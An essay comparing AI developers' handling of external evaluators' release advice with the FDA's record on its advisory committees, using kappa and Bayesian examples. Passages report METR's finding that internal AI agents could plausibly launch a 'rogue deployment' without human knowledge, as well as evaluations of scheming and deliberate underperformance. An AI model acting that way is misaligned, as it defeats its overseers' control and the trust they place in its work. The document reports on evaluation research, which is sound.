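# How Much Weight External Evaluators' Recommendations Should Carry in AI Release Decisions

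## Who evaluates frontier models and who decides on their release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to one year behind the state of the art. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Before launching a model, these companies test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they usually let outsiders test it too. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a company's safety practices. Occasionally, an evaluator also recommends for or against release. The company makes the release decision, meaning whether to make the model available to the public or to customers, and is free to ignore this advice. In the United States, no public authority has to approve the release.

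The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, has long asked panels of outside experts for advice and sometimes decides against it. Its record is probably the best evidence on how much such advice counts in practice. The comparison with AI companies needs some care, though, because they sell the models they are deciding whether to release.

### From a training run to a release

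Developers save copies of a frontier model, called snapshots or checkpoints, during training, which can take months. The later stages of training shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses, so it matters which snapshot an evaluator received, since two snapshots of the same eventual product can act quite differently. According to OpenAI's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), outside testers of its o3 model got both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Evaluators do not always get both. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a running list of the models this evaluator has tested, refers to an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4.

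A company's own staff are often the first to use a model, and this internal deployment can begin well before launch. In February and March 2026, the evaluator METR examined the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though they could not have made it highly robust. This danger exists before launch, so advice on release comes too late to address it. That is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal deployment as well as the products on sale.

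As launch approaches, outside teams test the model while the developer runs its own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside teams studied GPT-5's autonomous work over long stretches, deception, planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. The teams working on biology and hacking had the model both with and without its safeguards, which let them compare what it could do with how much of that a customer could access. Several teams could also read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, because it may reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Developers often summarize such findings in the system card, the document they publish with a new model.

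Developers set out their procedure for approving a release in a safety framework, a policy that each company writes for itself. The framework also covers the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The outside evaluator is therefore one of several advisers, and the internal group is closer to the decision.

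Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit can now take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The announced terms do not give Transluce a say in any release.

### The evaluators

Many of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free model access from them. SecureBio works on biological risks, and its Virology Capabilities Test was among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

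The UK and US governments have their own evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two bodies' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Developers can make such fixes without anyone asking whether the model should be released at all.

Commercial firms also evaluate frontier models. Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests hacking abilities, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research will do so with a team of six, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

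Most of these organisations are specialists. A virologist's tests, for example, don't show whether a model will deceive its users. Whoever decides on the release has to consider all the risks together, along with the product's value to its users.

### Four things an evaluator may deliver

Evaluators' reports differ in kind, and it is easy to read one kind as another.

A measurement is a number or an observation about the model. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are improving rapidly at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. A time horizon alone does not show whether it is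 wise to give a model a task of that length.

A judgement of risk is an estimate of how likely a model is to cause harm, given what it can do, the safeguards around it and the people who would use it. Apollo Research, for example, concluded that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. That conclusion rests partly on measurements and partly on assumptions about the world that no test of the model can settle.

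An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company kept a rule or told the truth. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim or commitment, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of models and companies. An audit in their sense does both. When the rule comes from the company's own safety framework, a clean opinion is worth about as much as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores rate the rules rather than compliance with them, so a company could score well and still break its own rules.

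A judgement of risk and an audit opinion in the same document can lead readers to different conclusions about whether to worry. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

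A deployment recommendation is explicit advice on whether a model should be deployed and under what conditions, if any. No measurement, risk judgement or audit opinion implies one. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model solves 70 of 100 problems in laboratory virology, where specialists solve 40. It judges that releasing the model would raise the yearly chance of someone causing a serious outbreak from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. An auditor confirms that the developer ran every test its framework required. A sensible person might accept the added risk if the model is also the first that can find treatments for several common cancers, but probably not if it is a slightly better writing assistant. The score, risk estimate and audit opinion are the same in both cases, but the benefit differs, and the evaluator was not asked to assess it. Even people who agree on the benefit may disagree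 about whether a company is entitled to impose such a risk on everyone else, or whether to limit the release to vetted laboratories.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes two steps that established risk management keeps apart: risk analysis, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of a harm, and the decision about whether the risk is acceptable, which the standards rather confusingly call "risk evaluation."

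Most external evaluators today stop before advising on release. Apollo Research's list has sixteen entries for the period from August 2024 to July 2026. Nine describe only what a model did or could do, six give a judgement of risk, and the entry for Claude Opus 4.6 records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. None contains advice on release, not even the entry for Claude Opus 4, although Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying the early snapshot it had tested. The entries are short summaries, so Apollo may have given other advice that they omit. METR similarly says it aims to publish evidence so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions, and it designed the Frontier Risk Report to be repeated periodically instead of tying it to particular launches.

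Evaluators also make recommendations about how developers test their models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI reports that it changed the procedure in response, and that it published its reasons for not adopting some of the suggestions. The assessors advised on method, and OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

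There is a decent case for evaluators describing the risk without judging whether it is acceptable. Expertise in viruses or deceptive models gives nobody special standing to decide how much risk other people should bear. But somebody has to make that decision, and if the evaluator doesn't, the company selling the model will.

### The FDA's committees as a comparison

The FDA consults advisory committees of outside experts, which include medical professionals, scientists, patient advocates and industry representatives. A committee meets in public and votes on questions the agency has chosen, such as whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks or whether the agency should approve or withdraw it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* explains that these votes are only advice. The FDA's leadership decides, and it gave the Alzheimer's drug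 aducanumab accelerated approval despite the committee's clear opposition.

The FDA also has considerable freedom over whether to consult its committees. They had considered 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 and 6% of those it approved in 2021. Any count of how often the agency follows its committees therefore covers only the drugs on which it consulted them.

The committees are a useful comparison because a vote on approval is very nearly a deployment recommendation. Outside experts review the evidence and answer a question close to "should this go on sale?", and then someone who can disagree with them makes the decision. Both answers are on the record for many drugs over many years, so researchers can compare them. AI evaluation has no similar record, because deployment recommendations are few and the public learns of them mostly when a developer or an evaluator chooses to publish.

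The most obvious difference is that the FDA does not sell drugs, so it earns nothing from sales when it goes against a committee's vote. A developer that releases a model against an evaluator's advice gets the revenue and keeps up with its rivals. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest because the same company pursues capability, speed and market position while deciding when its own system is too risky to release.

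The FDA also has its own physicians and statisticians, who go through the applicant's data themselves, so a decision against the committee can rest on a second opinion from people who do not work for the drug's maker. An AI developer can get a second opinion from its safety team, which may know the model far better than any outside evaluator does. That gives the developer good reason to disagree with an evaluator sometimes. But the developer employs the team, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on such teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An FDA decision to overrule its committee is therefore stronger evidence that the committee was wrong than a developer's decision to overrule an evaluator is that the evaluator was wrong. A rate of disagreement that seems healthy at the FDA might be worrying at a company.

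The FDA must also apply a legal standard of proof, which for a new drug includes substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that it works. The applicant must supply that evidence before the drug can be marketed. An AI developer, by contrast, measures its model against a framework that it wrote and can rewrite. A few new laws require some outside review, but by default the model is released unless the company itself holds it back.

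An FDA committee reviews the drug that the company means to sell, but an AI evaluator may have tested a snapshot that the developer went on training for weeks afterwards. The developer can then release the finished model against the evaluator's advice without disputing the advice, by saying that the model has changed. Sometimes that will be true, but an outsider can check it only if someone independent has tested the later version too.

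## What it means to give a recommendation weight

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the decision matched the recommendation, and it is easy to count once both are public. Influence is the difference the recommendation made to the decision. It is harder to observe because it depends on what the decision-maker would have done without the recommendation. If a developer has already settled on a launch when it receives a favourable report, its decision matches the recommendation, but the report had no influence. Another developer might hear advice against release, spend a month building a new safeguard and then launch anyway. That counts as a disagreement, although the advice changed the product. A developer may also fix a problem because it expects an evaluator to find it, in which case the evaluator had influence before it wrote its report.

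How much influence the advice should have is a separate question, and the answer depends on how reliable the adviser is, what the decision-maker already knows and how serious a mistake would be.

### Three explanations of a high agreement rate

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) report that the FDA acted in line with 88% of its drug committees' votes between 2010 and 2021. They suggest that the committees may persuade the agency, or may predict what it was going to do anyway, which would not be surprising when both have the same trial data. The agency may also organise a committee in a way that favours the decision it wants. The 88% rate is consistent with any of these explanations or a mixture of them.

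To tell whether the advisers persuade the agency or only predict its decisions, we would want to know the agency's provisional view before the vote. The vote will usually match that view, and we learn little from those cases. We learn more when the two conflict, because the agency will often adopt the advisers' position if they persuade it, but will usually keep its own if they only predict its decisions.

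An experiment would be an even better way to measure influence. Suppose a regulator randomly assigned experts to two panels, gave both the same file and looked at only one panel's vote. Without influence, both votes would match the regulator's decision equally often. If the decision more often matched the vote the regulator saw, the difference would be due to that vote's influence.

The research on the FDA is all observational. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed fifteen studies and noted that committee votes and agency decisions can agree closely even if the votes have no effect. Only one of the fifteen, by Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer in 2011, set out to estimate the votes' influence. It modelled the agency's choice to consult a committee as well as the approval itself, and found that a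 drug was more likely to be approved, and was approved sooner, when a larger share of the committee voted for it. This is some evidence of persuasion. But excellent trial results will lead both the committee and the agency to favour a drug, and Forrest and colleagues note that few of the fifteen studies considered the clinical evidence alongside the other factors they tested.

Any signs that the agency is arranging the answer will be in its choice of members, its wording of the question and its decision to consult at all. Daval and Kesselheim (2023), in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*, point out that the FDA does not routinely explain its choices about when to consult and what to ask. The wording varies a good deal. Some committees vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but those reviewing the cancer drugs selinexor and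 olaparib voted on whether approval should "be delayed" until more trial results came in. Members could easily answer yes to both questions about the same drug.

One could test for this by asking two halves of a panel differently worded questions, or by comparing agreement on drugs that an agency chose to refer with agreement on drugs that a rule obliged it to refer. Much lower agreement under the rule would suggest that the agency had been picking cases where it expected support. Forrest and colleagues think that selective referral may account for part of the agreement in the published studies. Selective referral could also reduce agreement, since Lavertu and Weimer found that the FDA often consults when it is uncertain, and hard cases ought to produce more disagreement. An AI developer has at least as much ability to influence the answer, because it usually chooses the evaluator and supplies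 the model snapshot.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Agreement rates also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If an evaluator reviews 100 models and advises against releasing two, and the developer releases all 100 without reading the reports, the agreement rate is still 98%.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

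kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two parties would agree if each kept its own proportions of yes and no but their answers were unrelated. Here the evaluator favours release 98% of the time and the developer always releases, so they would agree on release in 0.98 × 1 = 98% of cases and never agree on holding back. Observed agreement is also 98%, so kappa is 0, which means they agree no more often than expected by chance. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

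Now suppose the developer holds back two models, one of which the evaluator had advised against. The agreement rate is still 98%, because the developer and evaluator disagree about two of the 100 models. Expected agreement is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 96.1%, and kappa rises to about 0.49. For the FDA's decisions on new drugs, Daval and colleagues' counts one year after each vote give a kappa of about 0.69, so chance cannot explain most of that agreement.

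But kappa still measures only agreement. A committee that perfectly predicted the agency's decisions but had no effect on them would score 1. Kappa also treats releasing a model against advice the same as holding one back against advice, although the consequences are very different.

### What psychologists have measured

In the laboratory it is possible to see what people thought before they heard the advice. Psychologists ask a participant, whom they call the judge, for a numerical estimate. They then show the judge someone else's estimate and ask for a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the judge moved, as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

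weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who ignores advice gives it a weight of 0, and one who adopts it completely gives it a weight of 1. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of a judge who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and hears 1830 from an adviser. If the judge's final answer is 1885, the judge has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, which is a weight of about 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have produced the correct answer.

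*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of this kind and a fourth on how much people would pay for advice. Participants gave advice less weight than their own opinions. In the first study, 25 students in Israel estimated the dates of historical events and gave the advice an average weight of 0.29. Participants also formed opinions of an adviser quickly, and advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

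In Yaniv's later experiment, students discounted advice more than its accuracy justified. Thirty students dated fifteen events from the previous 300 years, then saw estimates that a computer had picked at random from those of earlier students. They earned a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average. The earlier students were about as accurate as the participants, so something near equal weighting made sense, and Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight for the advice was 0.44. The participants' average was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. The half who knew more gave advice less weight (0.20) than the half who knew less (0.33).

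Even so, the advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by the missing 0.17 would have cut it only slightly further. When the task is to estimate a quantity, most of the benefit comes from hearing a second opinion, and the exact weight matters little. I don't expect this to hold for release decisions, where the answer is yes or no and a modest change in weight can change it.

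A second experiment by Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the judge's first estimate. The more knowledgeable judges gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own view and 0.17 to advice far from it. A developer's safety team is a very knowledgeable judge. If it behaves like these students, it will give an evaluator's report the least weight when the report differs most from what the team believed. That may be sensible if distant advice is usually wrong, but it could also cause the team to miss a danger it had not imagined.

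Larger bodies of evidence support the same conclusion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. The advice's actual accuracy did not independently predict the weight people gave it, though the researchers could code accuracy for only about a third of the results.

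People can give advice the wrong weight even when they know how accurate their advisers are. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 participants to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. The researchers compared the participants with a statistical model that made the best possible use of what each participant knew. In the first experiment, the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, but participants gave their advice a weight of 0.36 when 0.5 would have been right. The shortfall was largest with the better advisers. When the adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, the participant's accuracy rose by 16 points but remained 12 points below the model's. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants their own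 accuracy and each adviser's, and the errors persisted.

However, a mean weight of 0.3 need not describe anyone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice, a warning that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* attributes to the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. In Yaniv's first experiment, the advice had a weight of 0.3 or less in 58% of the answers and 0.7 or more in 22%. A developer that ignored two evaluators and deferred entirely to a third would also average about 0.3.

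In experiments where students guess dates, they tend to discount advice even though their advisers have no reason to mislead them. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* makes the reasonable point that people bring habits from a world in which trusting too much can do serious harm. I would be wary of applying the numbers to companies, which have products to sell, but the method is more useful. It requires the evaluator to give a probability rather than a plain recommendation for or against release. If a developer writes down a 5% chance that its model is unsafe, the evaluator says 30% and the developer's final estimate is 10%, the developer has moved a fifth of the way towards the evaluator's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.2. The calculation is only possible if the developer records its first estimate before it sees the evaluator's report.

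### How far advice should move a decision

The standard account of how evidence should change a belief is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the developer gave to the model being unsafe before hearing the advice, and the posterior odds are the odds the developer should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that advice if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe.

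Suppose a developer estimates after its own testing that its model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the evaluator advises against releasing 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it advises against releasing this one, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 19 and the probability that the model is unsafe rises to 8/27, or about 30%. If it advises in favour of release, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and the probability falls to about 1.2%.

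Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are unsafe and 950 are safe. The evaluator advises against releasing 40 of the unsafe models and 95 of the safe ones, so about 30% of its 135 warnings are about unsafe models. It passes the other 865 models, of which 10 are unsafe.

Whether a 30% chance is enough to stop the release depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 10 and holding back a safe one causes a loss of 1. If the probability that the model is unsafe is p, the expected loss is 10p from releasing it and 1 − p from holding it back. These are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, the developer should hold the model back. So with a 5% prior, the developer should follow the recommendation, because adverse advice raises the probability well above the threshold and favourable advice leaves it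 well below.

With a prior of 0.5%, the same adverse advice from the same evaluator raises the probability that the model is unsafe only to about 4%, so the developer should release the model. It would be overruling the evaluator without thinking any less of its work. Across 1,000 models with this prior, five are unsafe, and releasing everything produces a total loss of 50. Following the evaluator every time produces a loss of about 110, nearly all of it from holding back safe models. With the 5% prior, the loss is 500 from releasing everything and 195 from following the evaluator.

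Given these error rates and costs, the advice should change the decision only when the prior lies between about 1.2% and 31%. Below that range the developer should release whatever the evaluator says, and above it the developer should hold the model back even if the evaluator is content. A record of zero influence is therefore not always a sign that anyone behaved badly. The range moves with the stakes, though. If an unsafe release costs 100 instead of 10, the threshold drops to about 1%, and adverse advice should stop the release even with the 0.5% prior. (A developer that bears only part of the harm will be tempted to use the smaller number.)

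In the example with the 5% prior, 95 of the 135 warnings concern safe models. An evaluator performing exactly as described would be wrong about 70% of the time when it advised against release, and the developer would still be right to follow its advice every time. I suspect developers would find this hard to do in practice. If advisers lose a good reputation as easily as Yaniv and Kleinberger found, a few apparent false alarms could lead a company to stop listening to an evaluator whose advice it should follow.

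The calculation's weak point is its inputs. Evaluators have not yet made enough deployment recommendations for anyone to calculate their error rates, though a developer could estimate an evaluator's rates roughly by testing it on models with planted dangers. The prior is a bigger problem because it is a judgement. A company that wants to launch can justify ignoring almost any warning by saying afterwards that it had always thought the risk was tiny. Writing down the prior in advance, with reasons, makes this harder.

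### Shared tests and shared blind spots

The likelihood ratio has to reflect what the advice adds to what the developer already knows. If an evaluator reruns the developer's tests and reports the same results, the ratio is 1 and the probability should not change, however good the tests are.

Most cases are less extreme. Imagine 100 unsafe models. The developer catches 75 of them in its own tests and withdraws them. The evaluator uses similar methods, so it would catch the same 75, plus five of the 25 that the developer missed. Overall, it detects 80% of unsafe models, as in the original example. But the developer only needs advice about models that have passed its own tests, and among those the evaluator detects five out of 25 unsafe models, or 20%. If it still advises against 10% of the safe models that get that far, the likelihood ratio for adverse advice is 2 instead of 8.

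With a 5% prior, adverse advice now raises the probability that the model is unsafe to 9.5%, barely over the threshold. Favourable advice lowers it only to 4.5%, which hardly justifies asking for the advice. An evaluator that detected only half of all unsafe models would be more useful if that half included most of the ones the developer had missed.

With the 0.5% prior, one adverse recommendation raised the probability to about 4%. Suppose a second evaluator with the same error rates also advises against release, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first evaluator's. The likelihood ratios then multiply to 64 and the probability rises to about 24%, which is more than enough to stop the release. If both evaluators ran the same tests on the same snapshot, the second recommendation adds very little.

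### Why adverse and favourable advice can deserve different weight

An evaluator has one error rate for false alarms (advising against a safe model) and another for misses (failing to advise against an unsafe one). These rates affect the two kinds of advice differently. The table applies the 5% prior to four evaluators, with the same release threshold of about 9%.

| Evaluator | Advises against unsafe models | Advises against safe models | Chance unsafe after adverse advice | Chance unsafe after favourable advice |
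|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Shares the developer's blind spots | 20% | 10% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Speaks up only with firm evidence | 30% | 1% | 61% | 3.6% |
| Objects to most models | 99% | 60% | 8% | 0.1% |

An evaluator that objects only when it has firm evidence misses most unsafe models, so its approval is weak evidence of safety, but a developer should take its objections very seriously. This probably applies to a team that has had a few days with a model. The team may well miss a real problem, but if it finds a way to make the model help with a weapon, and the developer can reproduce it, there is little doubt that the problem exists. For an evaluator that dislikes almost every release, the reverse is true, so its objections should not stop a launch, but its approval is very reassuring. An evaluator's interests can produce either pattern. For example,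 it may object only on firm evidence because it fears losing access to the next model.

A developer already accounts for the harm an unsafe release would do when it sets the threshold for release. If it also gives adverse advice extra weight because of that harm, by inflating the likelihood ratio, it counts the harm twice.

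## How often the FDA follows its advisory committees

The FDA's record shows how one decision-maker treats favourable and adverse advice. Researchers have compared several hundred committee votes since 2008 with the agency's later decisions. The decisions matched the votes between 78% and 88% of the time, depending on the study. These rates are high, but lower than the "more than 90%" that people often quote, according to Audrey Zhang, who led one of the studies (BioWorld, 2019). When the FDA disagreed with its advisers, one study found that it was usually stricter than they were, and another found that it was usually more lenient. Both results are correct, and they differ mostly because the researchers waited different lengths of time before checking what the FDA had decided.

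### The main counts

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 through 2015. The FDA held 759 committee meetings in those years, of which 404 included a vote, and the researchers analysed 376. According to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), 271 of the votes concerned the first approval of a product, 78 a new use for a product already on sale, and 27 a safety measure such as a new warning or a withdrawal. Zhang and colleagues reduced each meeting to a single yes-or-no question and checked what the FDA did within a year. The agency acted in line with the vote in 78% of cases.

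The more united a committee was, the more often the FDA agreed with it. This may be because lopsided votes are more persuasive, or because strong evidence convinces nearly everyone, including the FDA's own reviewers. Either way, a narrow vote is a weaker signal. In 2019 the FDA approved the cancer drug selinexor after its advisers had voted 8 to 5 against, but two changed votes would have reversed the recommendation. Counting 8–5 and 13–0 as the same "no" discards much of the committee's advice. Zhang and colleagues found no similar link between FDA disagreement and either press coverage or the statements of public speakers at the meeting.

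The 88% figure comes from Daval and colleagues, who reviewed the minutes of all 409 meetings the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. They could match 298 votes to an outcome, and the FDA had acted in line with 262 of them. The rate was almost the same for new drugs (88%), new uses of existing drugs (89%) and safety measures (88%). It varied more from year to year, with a low of 73% in 2014, but showed no trend.

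Two smaller counts give similar results. 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for committee hearings, looked at 133 meetings on drugs, biological products and devices from 2017 through 2022. The FDA agreed with the committee 86% of the time, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports agreement for 75 of 88 meetings, or 85%.

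Pink Sheet presents the difference between 78% and 86% as a rise in agreement since 2015, and it may be right. Consistent with that, Daval and colleagues cite an older study in which the FDA agreed with only 72% of votes on new drugs between 1997 and 2006. But the studies include different kinds of vote. Zhang and colleagues included votes on safety measures, on which the FDA and its advisers disagreed almost half the time. Leaving those out raises their figure only from 78% to 80%, so safety votes explain at most a small part of the gap.

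Close agreement between committees and the agency was also the most consistent finding in the review by Forrest and colleagues. Several independent teams reported it, but their data overlapped because studies covering 2010 to 2015 count many of the same votes. The agreement among teams is therefore a good check on the counting, but it adds less new evidence than the number of studies suggests.

### Yes votes and no votes after one year

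Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs are the most useful because they separate votes for approval from votes against it. Committees voted on a drug's first approval at 219 meetings, with 149 votes for approval, 66 against and four ties. Excluding the ties, the drugs' approval status one year after each vote was as follows.

| Committee's vote | FDA approved within a year | FDA had not approved within a year | Total |
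|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 | 22 | 149 |
| Against approval | 8 | 58 | 66 |
| Total | 135 | 80 | 215 |

The committee's vote matched the FDA's decision in 185 of 215 cases, or 86%. Both favoured approval in 127 cases and both opposed it in 58. The committees voted yes in 69.3% of cases (149/215) and the FDA approved 62.8% of the drugs (135/215), so by chance both would favour approval in 0.693 × 0.628 = 43.5% of cases and both would oppose it in 0.307 × 0.372 = 11.4%, a total of about 55%. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, is (0.860 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549), or about 0.69.

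A company awaiting a vote would probably care more about how often approval follows each kind of vote. The FDA approved 85% of drugs within a year of a yes vote and 12% within a year of a no vote, so approval was about seven times as likely after a yes. Over that first year, the agency went against yes and no votes about equally often (15% and 12% of the time).

### Why the FDA looks strict in one study and lenient in another

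In Zhang and colleagues' data, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 of the 83 disagreements (75%). Daval and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the FDA more often approved a drug after a no vote than refused one after a yes vote. But they based this on checking the drugs again on 30 November 2022, more than seven years after the average vote. By then the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 drugs with a yes vote (97%) and 20 of the 60 with a no vote (33%). The totals are slightly smaller than before because the researchers dropped eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced.

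The next table shows only the disagreements over first approvals, except that the industry count also includes some new uses of existing products.

| Study | When the researchers looked | Not approved after a yes vote | Approved after a no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Within one year | 48 | 8 |
| 3D Communications, in Pink Sheet | At the FDA's first decision | 12 | 6 |
| Daval and colleagues | After one year | 22 | 8 |
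| Daval and colleagues | In November 2022 | 5 | 20 |

The last two rows describe nearly the same set of votes. After one year, 73% of the disagreements were cases where the FDA had not approved a drug that its advisers favored, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' result. By late 2022, that share had fallen to 20%. It fell because the FDA can approve a drug later but seldom withdraws an approval. Each later approval removes a disagreement if the committee voted yes and creates one if it voted no.

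None of this shows in the headline figures, where agreement on new drugs goes from 86% to 88% between the two dates and kappa stays at about 0.68 or 0.69.

The one-year counts also make the FDA look strict for a simpler reason. Committees vote yes more than twice as often as they vote no, so the FDA has more yes votes to go against. Even if it went against yes and no votes at the same rate, most of its disagreements would be refusals.

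### Late approvals and overrulings

Few of the 20 approvals after a no vote were clear cases of the FDA overruling its advisers on substantially the same evidence. At least 12 came more than a year after the vote. Among all the drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median time to approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote, which is long enough to finish another trial. Daval and colleagues think many of the late approvals may have been based on new evidence, but they did not establish what new evidence each drug had.

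A simple count of votes and outcomes can be misleading, as the cancer drug pembrolizumab shows. FDA advisers voted to defer a new use of the drug, in a type of breast cancer, until the results of a trial came in. The FDA approved that use after it had the results. The agency did what the committee suggested, but a count would include this as an approval after an adverse vote. Advisers also voted to wait for trial results on selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results came in, which looks much more like overruling its advisers.

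In RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations* ("adcomm" is short for "advisory committee"), the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter suggests that the FDA is really asking its advisers, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" On that reading, a no vote means "not yet", and approving the drug two years later doesn't go against the committee's advice.

The FDA asked committees to vote a second time on only eight drugs. Six of those had lost the first vote, and all six won the second. The FDA then approved all eight. This suggests that new evidence often changes advisers' minds, although the drugs that got a second vote may have been the ones with the strongest new case. The FDA approved another 20 drugs after a no vote without holding a second vote, so nobody knows how many of them the committees would have supported by then.

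The FDA sometimes turns down a product after a yes vote because it can wait for more evidence, whereas the committee has to vote that day on the evidence it has. The FDA can send the company a "complete response letter", which declines the application and explains what is missing, and look again when the company answers. Of the 48 new products in Zhang and colleagues' data that the FDA turned down after a favourable vote, 29 later won approval.

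The safety votes fit the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues counted 27 safety votes and found that the FDA had failed to act on 12 of them within a year. Daval and colleagues, with longer follow-up, found that the agency had gone against only 3 of 26. Their sample excluded devices, but slow action probably explains part of the gap. In the first year, the FDA seems strict about new products and relaxed about safety warnings, but in both cases it has mostly just not acted. Zhang suspected that the agency was avoiding new actions to protect its credibility.

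At an AI company, the same reluctance to act would produce the opposite result, because a release usually goes ahead if nobody intervenes. Timing would also be a bigger problem in counting how often AI companies follow evaluators' advice. A drug company may need years to run another trial, while an AI developer can have a new snapshot in weeks, and almost any recommendation against release will eventually be followed by the release of some improved version. A fair count would have to specify the model version and the date in advance.

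### The drugs that no committee saw

*Unwanted advice?* (2022), an earlier study by Joseph Daval, Ameet Sarpatwari and Aaron Kesselheim, started with all 482 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 through 2021. According to Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, 114 of them had first gone to a committee, with 104 receiving a yes vote and 10 a no vote. The other 368, about three-quarters, were approved without going to a committee.

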